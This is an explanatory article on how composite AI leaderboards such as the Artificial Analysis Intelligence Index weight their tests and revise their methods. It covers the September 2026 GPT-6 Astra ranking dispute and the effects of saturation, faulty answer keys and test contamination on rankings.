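# Bias in revisions of AI ranking leaderboards, and how to audit their changelogs

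## How a composite leaderboard produces a ranking, and what a revision can change

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by how well they do on tests. Some leaderboards use a single test, while a composite index combines the results of several into one score. The index's publisher decides the method, runs the component tests on each model and ranks the models by their combined scores. Businesses look at such scores when they choose a model, and at least one government has used them to decide which vendors, the companies that develop and sell the models, should keep receiving public support.

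Publishers keep revising these indexes. A revision is any change to an index's tests, weights, graders, settings or score scale, and the changelog is the publisher's dated record of revisions. A revision can move one vendor's model above another's even though neither model has changed. When that happens just after a big launch, people suspect the publisher of helping a vendor. People voiced this suspicion loudly in September 2026, when the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, probably the best-known composite index of language models, had three versions in use within five days. Whether such suspicions are fair depends first on how the index calculates its scores, and also on motives and dates.

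### From test results to a rank

The publisher first runs every model on every component test. In some tests, a program checks the result, for instance by running the model's code. In others, an AI model called a grader model assesses whether the work is good enough. Longer tasks also need a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, limits and instructions. Each test produces a score, usually the share of tasks the model got right.

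The publisher then puts these numbers on a common scale, say 0 to 100, gives each test a weight, and adds up:

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's score on test i, wᵢ is the weight of that test, and the weights sum to 1. The model with the highest S comes first.

The weights express a judgement about which abilities matter, and they can decide the order by themselves. Take two invented models and two tests:

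| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Index at weights 50/50 | Index at weights 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 56 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 57.5 | 57 |

With equal weights, A leads by 2.5 points. If ten percentage points of weight move from the first test to the second, B leads by one point. B ranks first whenever the first test counts for less than three sevenths of the total, about 43%, and no test result can determine whether its weight should be above or below that threshold.

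More generally, a change of weights Δwᵢ changes A's lead over B by Σ Δwᵢ(xᵢᴬ − xᵢᴮ). In the example, that is −0.1 × 20 plus 0.1 × −15, or −3.5 points. A model that beats another on every test therefore stays ahead whatever the weights, so reweighting can reorder two models only if each beats the other on at least one test. A test on which all models score about the same hardly affects the ranking, however much weight it carries. This usually happens because of saturation, when top models score so high on a test that it no longer separates them.

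### The make-up of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, has used version 5.0.1 of its index since November 2026. This version has nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for 25% of the score.

| Category | Component test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce files for 91 tasks in simulated business projects | 15% |
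| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | Complete 657 workflows across simulated office apps | 5% |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | Answer 100 tasks about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make 132 changes to real open-source projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carry out 66 tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out 70 research tasks at the command line | 15% |
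| Science | CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) | Solve 40 hard physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer 3,000 factual questions, or admit not knowing | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 expert-level questions | 10% |

AA-Omniscience enters the sum twice, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not making things up.

For example, Raschka's (2026) gallery comparing language model designs lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 in Knowledge Work, 18.9 in Coding, 13.0 in Science and 31.7 in General. These scores average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. The two figures could differ by more, both because of rounding and because the AA-Briefcase score is not a percentage.

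In AA-Briefcase, grader models compare two models' work on the same task and pick the better one. Artificial Analysis combines many of these verdicts with results from a checklist of requirements to produce an Elo rating. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player gains points by beating others, and gains more for beating strong ones. On the standard scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, so the publisher has to fix one model's rating as a reference point, and here it sets GPT-5.5, at its medium reasoning setting, to 1000.

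To fit these ratings into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so GPT-5.5 (medium) gets 0.25. A 100-point difference in Elo changes the score on this test by 0.05, or the index by 0.75 points at the test's 15% weight. When Artificial Analysis adds a model, it freezes the rating used in the index. The rating on the model's own page can still change, so Raschka copies the official total instead of rebuilding it from the parts.

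### The kinds of revision

The changelog that Artificial Analysis publishes holds an example of nearly every kind of revision.

- Adding or dropping a test. In version 4.0, of January 2026, the publisher dropped three older tests, among them the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, and added three new ones. VentureBeat reported that top models went from 73 on the old version to 50 or below on the new one. A score from one version therefore cannot stand beside a score from another.
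- Reweighting. In June 2026 the share of the Agents category, where models work through tasks with tools, rose from 25% to 34%, while the General category fell from 25% to 18%.
- Replacing a grader model. In August 2026 GPT-5.6 Luna took over the marking of three tests from three different models. A stricter or looser grader need not treat all models alike. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges in AA-Briefcase to reduce bias towards work from a judge's own model family.
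- Changing the harness or the time limits. In September 2026 the publisher raised the time limit for running answers to SciCode, a test of scientific programming, from 60 to 300 seconds, because slow but correct code had counted as failed. Only models that had written such code stood to gain.
- Correcting questions or answer keys. For version 5.0, in October 2026, the publisher repaired ambiguous or faulty questions in AA-Omniscience. The size of the test matters a good deal here. At present weights one CritPt problem is worth 0.25 index points, and one HLE-Diamond question 0.01.
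- Rescaling Elo ratings. Also in autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis refitted the ratings of two tests with a new statistical model. It noted that the scores shifted while the order of models largely held. That is true of each test taken alone, but the index adds up gaps and ignores the order within a test. If a refit stretches the gap between two models by 100 points in AA-Briefcase, their index scores move 0.75 points apart, and two close neighbours can trade places.
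- Changing which settings of a model appear in the ranking. Vendors offer many models at several levels of reasoning effort, and each level can have its own row. In a copy of the version 4.0 table dated 31 May 2026, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), GPT-5.5 scores 60, 59 or 57 depending on the level.

A leaderboard's publisher also chooses whether to count models that nobody can currently buy. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 60 points but was unavailable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 followed with 56 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 55. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was therefore five points with Fable 5 counted and one point without it.

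### Unequal effect, bias and favouritism

People who argue about a revision often confuse three claims. The first is that the revision had an unequal effect, meaning that it moved some vendors' scores more than others', whatever the reason. The second is bias, meaning that the publisher's way of revising tends to help some vendors beyond what their models' abilities warrant, whether or not the publisher intends it. The third and most serious is favouritism, meaning that the publisher chose or timed a revision because of whom it would help.

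Nearly every revision has an unequal effect. In the invented example, the new weights lower A's score by four points and B's by half a point. The publisher could have avoided this only if the two models had differed by the same amount on both tests, which almost never happens with real models. A list of which models rose and fell after a revision is therefore weak evidence of anything worse than an unequal effect. Someone also chose the old weights, which suited A as much as the new ones suit B.

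Bias is harder to show because it requires evidence of the models' ability from outside the index. Without that evidence, we can't tell whether a revision introduced an error or removed one. Bias is also a tendency, so showing it normally takes a series of revisions. It can arise unintentionally. Suppose a publisher rechecks a test only when a famous model does badly on it. Every correction may be right, but the errors that hurt obscure models stay in place.

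Scores alone cannot establish favouritism, because it depends on the publisher's reasons for making a change. Evidence of those reasons would have to come from sources such as messages, payments or the dates of decisions. Favouritism also does not always make a ranking less accurate. Adding a test to please a vendor would be improper, but the test could still be a good one, and the new ranking might be more accurate than the old.

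George Cameron, co-founder and chief product officer of Artificial Analysis, addressed two of the three claims in an interview with ZDNet Korea on 14 September 2026. 장 (2026) reported in *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"* that Cameron called it natural for scores and ranks to change as the index develops. He denied that the latest version was a reaction to any particular event, and said that the company applies the same tests to every model and does not adjust its method to suit one. Cameron therefore conceded unequal effect and denied favouritism. His answers do not rule out bias, because a publisher can apply the same method to every model but have chosen that method after seeing who would gain from it.

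### What a rank was worth in South Korea

The background to the question put to Cameron was the Independent AI Foundation Model project, a contest run by South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT. Domestic teams build large AI models with state support, and the weakest are eliminated round by round. Motif Technologies, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research entered the second round, which ended in August 2026. The ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis to score their models on version 4.1.1 of the index, according to *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026).

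The index supplied 25 of the contest's 100 points, a Korean government agency's own benchmark 15, a committee of experts 35, and panels of users 25. A lot of money depended on the total. Han and Kim (2026) reported in *Second Round of Dokpamo* that each of the three surviving teams was to get the use of about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, at a leasing cost of some 40 billion won per team.

The ministry released the full scores only after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. The table uses the figures from Kim (2026), *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, with the four parts other than the index added together.

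| Team | Index score | Points from the index (of 25) | All other points (of 75) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35.0 | 8.8 | 61.8 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37.4 | 9.4 | 60.5 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31.0 | 7.8 | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 47.4 | 11.9 | 53.9 | 65.8 |

Motif won the index by ten points but was eliminated from the contest. The contest score is also a composite, and its weights lowered Motif's rank, just as the second set of weights lowered model A's. Each index point was worth a quarter of a contest point, so Motif's 16.4-point index lead over LG was worth only about four contest points. If the ministry had given the index roughly 38 points out of 100 and scaled everything else down in proportion, Motif would have narrowly beaten LG, and LG would have been eliminated instead.

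That is a large unequal effect, but it does not amount to favouritism. The ministry had consulted the teams before settling the criteria, as Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) also reported. The ministry says nobody objected to the final version before the evaluation began. Motif's complaint about fairness was that a famous company's name could have swayed the user panels if they knew who had made each model.

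The next round is to cut three teams to two, and its weights are again undecided. The ministry planned to discuss the criteria with the remaining teams, and participating companies wanted benchmarks to count for less, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*. This time the teams will have the second round's detailed scores when they discuss the weights. The index has also dropped five of the nine component tests behind the August scores, and it includes the other four only in newer editions.

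Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, proposed limiting a foreign index's influence by using it only as a pass mark or at a weight of 20 to 30%. In remarks quoted by 서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, Lee warned that giving it more influence would leave the national budget optimised for a foreign leaderboard. The second round's 25% weight was within Lee's range, but a revision that moved LG four index points closer to Upstage would still have put LG ahead.

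## Three index versions in five days: the GPT-6 Astra dispute of September 2026

Artificial Analysis scored the Korean teams on version 4.1.1 of its index, which lasted less than a month. In the first week of September 2026, the company replaced it with version 4.2 and then version 4.3. Over those days, OpenAI's newly launched GPT-6 Astra went from a tie with its predecessor to a tie for first place.

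### From launch to tie

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 on 6 August and called it a minor update. Most models moved by less than a point, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stayed first with 63. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained the most, at 2.7 points.

Three models then launched almost at once. On 1 September Artificial Analysis (2026) published its results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which overtook Opus 5 with a score of 66. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 at about the same time. On 3 September OpenAI launched Astra, calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

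Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points that day. *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quoted the company's original write-up, which placed Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous model), five points below Fable 5.1, and also behind Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis' page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, ranked it eighth among 202 models in its price class.

Version 4.2 followed on 4 September and version 4.3 on 7 September. The table has the scores of the five models at the centre of the dispute.

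| Model | Vendor | Version 4.1.1 (3 September) | Version 4.2 (4 September) | Version 4.3 (7 September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 66 | 57 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 61 | 55 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 63 (on 6 August) | no figure | 51 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | above Astra | below Astra | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 61 | about 51 | 47 |

The middle column is the least certain. The 57 and 55 come from secondary reports. In the text of its announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 first among the vendors' best models, Astra second and Meta third. It reported a four-point gain for Astra over Sol but gave no overall scores. Sol's 51 is Astra's 55 minus those four points. The scores are also rounded, so those tied at 53 could differ by almost a point.

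Every model with a full record lost points because the new tests were harder. Astra lost the fewest, so its five-point deficit to Fable 5.1 shrank to two points and then to zero. Sol lost 14 points, slightly more than Fable 5.1. The revisions therefore helped one OpenAI model relative to its rivals but not the other. Meta has at least as much reason to complain as Anthropic, since Muse Spark 1.3 went from ahead of Astra to five points behind it.

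On 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) published a rewritten launch article that opened with the tie. By then the company had also switched to a newer edition of one of the tests in its separate Coding Agent Index, which scores models together with their coding software. Astra's lead over Sol on that index had grown from two points on 3 September to seven, and Astra tied with Fable 5.1 there too, at 62.

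### What each version added, dropped and reweighted

Version 4.1.1 uses the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) set in June, because the August patch did not change them. The weights for later versions come from the version history on its methodology page.

| Component test | 4.1.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (work tasks from 44 occupations) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Briefcase (business projects) | – | 15% | 15% |
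| τ³-Banking (use of tools in banking) | 14% | 5% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | – | – | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 16% | 10% | 10%, new edition |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience (factual questions) | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | – | 10% | 10% |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 6% | 5% | 5% |
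| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 6% | – | – |
| CritPt (physics problems) | 6% | 10% | 10% |

Version 4.2 was the bigger revision. It changed every test's weight, moving 34 of the 100 percentage points between tests. It also partly reversed the June reweighting by raising the General category from 18% to 30% and lowering Agents from 34% to 30%.

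Version 4.3 kept the category weights but changed the tests within the categories. It replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) with Terminal-Bench 4.0 (66 tasks). By 7 September, 40% of the index came from AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, AutomationBench-AA and the new Terminal-Bench, none of which had counted towards Astra's score on 3 September.

Both versions also changed how the publisher ran or marked the tests. In version 4.2 it corrected the answer key of AA-LCR, gave slow SciCode programs more time, and reset the reference points of the two tests that use Elo ratings. In version 4.3 it changed how it passes page images to models in GDP.pdf. It also replaced the Terminal-Bench harness, Terminus 2, with a simpler one called mini-SWE-agent, as Artificial Analysis announced on X. Astra's results on the two editions of Terminal-Bench therefore come from different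 tasks run with different software.

These smaller changes can affect scores. Astra's score on GDP.pdf fell from 33.2% in the 4 September announcement to 31% in the 9 September article, and Sol's fell from 28.2% to 27%. The new image handling was introduced between those dates, though ordinary variation between runs could also account for some of the difference.

The four new tests did not all favor OpenAI. On AA-Briefcase, the most heavily weighted of them, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 took the first two places and Astra came third, about 85 Elo points above Sol. Astra led on GDP.pdf, where Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%.

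Astra led on both tests added in version 4.3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis reported 59.1% for Astra, 52.0% for Fable 5.1, 49.0% for Opus 5 and 39.9% for Sol. On AutomationBench-AA, a model gets partial credit for each objective it completes, but no credit for a task in which it breaks a rule. Astra scored 68.5%, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 came second with 66.7%. Astra fully completed 41.6% of the workflows without breaking a rule, compared with 32.1% for Fable 5.1.

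Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench were also two of the five benchmarks at the top of OpenAI's launch announcement. This overlap is weak evidence of bias, though it looks awkward for the index's publisher. Vendors naturally pick tests on which their models do well, and neither test is OpenAI's own. AutomationBench comes from Zapier, which sells workflow software, and an older edition of Terminal-Bench was already in the index.

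On GDPval-AA, by contrast, Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol, although Artificial Analysis had adapted the test from an OpenAI dataset. Astra also took far fewer turns per task, with 24 at its maximum setting, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. GDPval-AA had been the most heavily weighted test in version 4.1.1, at 20%, and version 4.2 halved that weight. Even at the old weight, 45 Elo points are worth only about half an index point, so this result explains little of Astra's poor start.

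### The reasons Artificial Analysis gave

On 4 September the company said it had "deliberately held back updates to keep the Index stable" through the recent big launches, but that models were now improving too fast for an interim update to wait. It had been working on version 5 for months, and released parts of it early in version 4.2. The announcement also promised more interim releases soon, so there was some warning of version 4.3.

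The other reasons were that top models had saturated GPQA Diamond and that Artificial Analysis wanted tasks closer to real work. It also wanted to make the index harder to game by giving more weight to tests whose questions or answers vendors cannot see. When version 4.3 came out, the company defended both revisions, saying that each change "stands on its own merits".

Outsiders can check some of this. The weight on tests with private questions or answers did rise as described, from 18% in version 4.1.1 to 40% in version 4.2 and 45% in version 4.3. The claim about version 5 also fits the version Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October, which kept all four September additions but halved the weight of GDP.pdf. OpenAI did not lead under that version either. Astra scored 57, behind Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

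We can't infer from version 5 what the plan was on 2 September. A company that had improvised the September changes to raise one model's score might have dropped them by version 5, but it might equally have kept them, to avoid embarrassment or because the tests turned out to be good.

The model page of 3 September is better evidence on that point. It already listed AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA as tests that Artificial Analysis ran outside the index, and 94 models had AA-Briefcase results. The company had clearly not put these two tests together overnight in response to Astra's score. The page also shows that the company could have known how Astra did on some of the candidate tests before deciding to include them.

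The explanation about stability is harder to assess. Artificial Analysis pointed out that eight months had passed since version 4.0, but it had changed several tests in June and three graders in August. 4 September was also a strange date for an update if the aim was to keep the method steady while vendors launched their models, since it came one day after Astra and three days after the results for Fable 5.1. In the company's defence, an update held back during a run of launches will eventually appear just after one of them, unless the launches pause.

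### How Astra did on other measures

The best-known outside comparison came from Epoch AI, a research group with a composite index of its own, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported these scores:

| Model | Epoch's overall index | Software engineering only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |
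| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – |

Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index. A buyer who wanted a model for programming still had reason to prefer Fable 5.1.

Epoch AI's scores are quite uncertain. GPT-5.5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, scores 161.7 with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9, or about three points either way. If the newer models have similar intervals, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 is very weak evidence that it is the better model, and its four-point lead over Sol is stronger evidence but not conclusive. Judged by Epoch's figures, version 4.1.1 was odd in putting Astra level with Sol. Versions 4.2 and 4.3 both put Astra clearly ahead of Sol and close to Fable 5.1, and Epoch's scores are too imprecise to show which of the two was more accurate.

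LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a French trade press article of 4 September, reported that neither Artificial Analysis nor Vals AI, another model evaluation company, had found a major advance. The article credited Astra with strength in agentic programming and far fewer made-up answers, but also noted an 83% price increase. Anyone who treats Artificial Analysis's first verdict as an obvious malfunction therefore has to explain why a second independent tester reached a similar one.

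The most flattering figures came from OpenAI, which reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Willison noted that the ARC-AGI-3 result came from OpenAI's custom harness, which let Astra reuse its earlier reasoning between requests. With the benchmark's default harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Which score is the fairer measure depends on the setup a customer would run.

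### How people reacted

Many commenters online thought the 3 September result was wrong. In their experience Astra was much better than Sol, and they could cite Epoch's index and other benchmarks in support. Some had distrusted the Artificial Analysis index for longer, because it ranked Opus 5 above the older Fable 5, which they had found better in their own work. This group saw the revision as a correction and questioned only whether the index was still worth following.

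Others objected mainly to the timing. One commenter saw nothing inaccurate or improper in version 4.2 but noticed that it helped OpenAI, and thought it would have looked better if released before Fable 5.1 and Astra launched. The commenter granted that vendors now release models so quickly that no date is ideal. Harsher critics said Artificial Analysis had found its own result embarrassing and hurried to make the index match what people expected. They were guessing about motive, and none produced evidence from inside the company.

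A third group objected on principle that a tester should not change a test because it dislikes the result, even when the result is wrong. At least one commenter made this objection while also saying that the old index was bad. Another replied that scientists do this all the time, since a strange result often reveals a flaw in an experiment, but conceded that such fixes tend to follow only bad results and suggested that Artificial Analysis commit to a fixed schedule of updates.

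One complaint unrelated to the choice of tests was that the publisher's charts plotted Astra at every level of reasoning effort but most rivals only at their highest, which made Astra look more dominant on cost and efficiency than it was. A commenter also wanted to see the data behind Artificial Analysis's claim that its scores had a margin of error of less than 1%, which it based on repeated runs of certain models. Even if that figure is correct, repeated runs measure only how much a score varies under a fixed method, and people were arguing about the method.

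## The case that revisions are needed maintenance

Even without revisions, an index gives misleading rankings, because some of its tests become too easy, some leak into training data, and some contained errors all along. This is the best reply to critics of the September revisions, who mostly treated the old method as the neutral starting point.

Leaving a test unchanged can put the wrong model first. Suppose model A is much better than model B at mathematics, but the mathematics test is so easy that both score 97. B scores five points higher on coding, so with equal weights it leads by 2.5 points overall. The publisher then switches to a harder mathematics test, on which A scores 70 and B scores 50, and A leads by 7.5 points. The switch helps A, but it is better justified than keeping the easy test, which helped B by hiding A's advantage in mathematics.

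### Tests that have become too easy

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the top models are close to the best level seen on it and the gaps between them are too small to distinguish from chance. To measure this, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the result of that division. It equals 1 when there is no gap and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. On a 198-question test where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, the standard error is about 9 points, R is 0.22 and the index is 0.95, which counts as very high.

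By this measure, 29 of the 60 tests the researchers studied had high or very high saturation. That count is sensitive to how the index treats test size. To stop huge tests from dominating the results, the researchers replaced the number of questions with its square root, so 198 questions count as 14. With all 198, the index in the example would be 0.49. The index sorts tests into five bands, and only 18% of the tests stayed in the same band when the researchers tried full test sizes, although the order from most to least saturated changed little.

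Saturation is the usual explanation for five retirements from the Artificial Analysis index in 2026. Version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench in January. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives evidence for the first two. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, has invested in Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 90.1% on MMLU-Pro. On AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition with 30 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% and Gemini 96.68%, a difference of about a sixteenth of a question. The article put LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, in the same group but gave no figures for it.

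In June, Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. In September the company gave the same reason for removing GPQA Diamond. It named no threshold in either announcement. But it still runs both tests on new models, so outsiders can check whether the top scores bunch together.

Version 4.0's harder tests left models more room to improve, but the top models still scored close together. GPT-5.2 led with 51, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 48. Even the DeepLearning.AI article, which welcomed the revision, said the new tests had failed to separate the leading models.

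Even new tests meant to be challenging for years now saturate within months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In *Separating Signal from Noise in Coding Evaluations*, OpenAI gives the example of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test it had recommended to replace an older one. Leading models' pass rate on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A publisher that revised its index once a year could spend part of each year ranking models on tests that barely separate them.

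The publisher can also remove saturated questions and keep the rest of the test. For version 5.0, Artificial Analysis left out 30 of the 70 CritPt physics problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. One reason for such pruning, given in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), is that most of the useful information in an ageing test comes from the few questions that are still hard and have not leaked.

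However, pruning has the side effect of widening the score gaps between the seven models. They all had full marks on the removed problems, so their order on CritPt stays the same, but each remaining problem is now worth 1/40 of the score instead of 1/70. Every gap is therefore 1.75 times as wide, and the hard subset at its 10% weight affects the ranking of these models as much as the full set would at 17.5%.

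### Tests with faults

Even careful checking leaves errors in a test. In *Why We No Longer Evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI describes how three experts reviewed each of 1,699 coding problems to produce a set of 500. The company later audited 138 of those 500, which its o3 model had not solved consistently, and still found errors. According to Akhtar and colleagues' summary of the audit, the tests in many cases rejected code that worked.

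Some repairs are justified regardless of who gains. SciCode's longer time limit is one, since slow code that reaches the right answer is still right. In the same release, Artificial Analysis corrected 16 of the 100 answer keys in AA-LCR. When a key is wrong, a model loses marks for a correct answer and can gain them by making the same mistake as the key. At AA-LCR's 5% weight, those 16 questions were worth 0.8 index points, enough to reorder models with close scores.

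Sometimes a publisher has to replace a grader model. While version 4.0 was in use, Google withdrew two Gemini models that marked AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA, so Artificial Analysis had to find substitutes. The withdrawal doesn't explain why it chose those particular substitutes, and that choice matters if graders give higher scores to work from their own model family. No withdrawal forced the later changes of grader. The company described the August move to GPT-5.6 Luna as an upgrade and said it had picked this model by comparing its verdicts with human judgement on two of the tests.

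The people who write the component tests also repair them. In version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers recalibrated the time, processing power and memory for each task, fixed some tasks and removed saturated ones. Models now hit fewer time limits and errors than in version 3.0. CritPt's developers improved their grading in November, and Artificial Analysis then regraded every model for version 5.0.1 of its index. Test developers have less reason than an index publisher to care about one index's ranking, although the publisher still decides when to adopt their repairs.

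### Leaked tests

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can reproduce an answer it could not have worked out, so its score rises without any gain in ability.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a direct way to catch this. The researchers gave each of four base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) some solved examples and a question from a public test, then let it keep writing past its answer. Some models reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the official answers, although none of this was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, in one case including a typo from the original.

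ERNIE had the highest average of the four models across 20 tests, at 85.2. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions without having seen them, so its average without the leak would likely be somewhere in between. But an index built on these tests would have ranked it first, with a lead that may have come from memorized answers.

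The results give mixed support for retiring the tests. The DeepLearning.AI article suggested contamination as one possible cause of the high scores on the tests dropped in January, but none of the four base models reproduced more than 0.4% of MMLU-Pro. ERNIE, however, reproduced 34.6% of GPQA-Main, the larger set that GPQA Diamond comes from.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is still in the index, may have leaked too. The test is public, but while working on a task, a model doesn't see the checks that decide whether it passes. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in those checks on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 1. When the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task about harmonising a chorale, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the checks enforce, although the task never mentions them.

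K3.1 Pro also had the top score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 67%, when version 5.0 of the index came out. Each task is worth about 0.15 index points, so nine undeserved passes would add about 1.4 points to its total. That is an upper estimate for those nine tasks, because an automatic judge identified the cases and a model that recalled a rule might have passed without recalling it.

However, leaks don't always change a ranking. If all models have memorised a test about equally, their scores rise together. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on four tests in their original wording and in paraphrase, where memorised wording should help less. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect serious leaks, since a model deliberately trained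 on the questions from one test fell 17 places on that test.

This weakens the case for revising an index because of leaks, though perhaps not by much. The models date from the time of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, well before the leaks described above. A correlation of 0.997 is also compatible with the changes people argue about. If the first of 47 models swapped places with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on down the table, the Spearman rank correlation would still be 0.997.

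### Private questions and public checking

Artificial Analysis has responded to leaks by relying more on tests with private questions or answers. After the September increases, it raised their share of the index again, to 60% in version 5. But version 5 also gave 15% to Terminal-Bench-Science, which is public and uses the same format as Terminal-Bench.

Keeping a test private makes leaks less likely, but a fixed private test can still leak, as *League of LLMs* (2025) points out. A publisher that tests a model on its vendor's servers has to send the vendor the questions. Secrecy may not keep a test hard either. Akhtar and colleagues found private tests about as saturated as public ones, although they sampled only four private ones.

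The main objection to private tests is that outsiders cannot check them. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes a trade-off between the transparency of open tests and the secrecy of private ones. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, add that the owner of a private test may do business with the vendors it tests.

AA-LCR's dataset is public, so anyone could have looked for its 16 wrong answer keys. But if AA-Omniscience has errors at a similar rate, outsiders can't find most of them and have to take the publisher's word that a revision corrected them. Under version 5, outsiders can rerun tests that make up at most 40% of the index.

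Artificial Analysis partly made up for this in version 5 by releasing a new public sample of AA-Omniscience questions, calibrated so that models score about the same on it as on the private ones. Outsiders can use the sample to judge the general quality of the questions, but not how well the publisher chose which ones to cut when it reduced the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. Models scored two points lower on average after that revision, but the median drop was only 0.6 points, so some models must have lost far more than most. CritPt has a different safeguard, since its developers' own server marks the answers.

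Private tests make it harder for a vendor to inflate its score, but they also make it harder to notice when a publisher favours a vendor.

### No neutral date

The timing of version 4.2 looks harder to defend than its contents. The defence is that models now launch too often for any revision date to be neutral, which one critic of the timing accepted. Version 4.0 had the same problem in January. VentureBeat noted that all three leading developers had released major models within a few weeks of one another, but described the response to the revision as largely positive.

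A publisher that knows about a fault and leaves it in place also affects the ranking. If Artificial Analysis had delayed version 4.2 until October, Claude Fable 5.1 would have kept its five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra for another month, on an index with a saturated science test and 16 wrong answer keys.

On this argument, an update's closeness to a launch is weak evidence of favouritism, at least until someone works out how often it would happen by chance. A publisher could still choose its update dates in a better way by announcing them a year ahead. Each date would still fall near some launch, but nobody could have picked it with that launch's scores in mind. Artificial Analysis did nearly the opposite by timing its updates according to launches.

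### Reasons that do not depend on the scores

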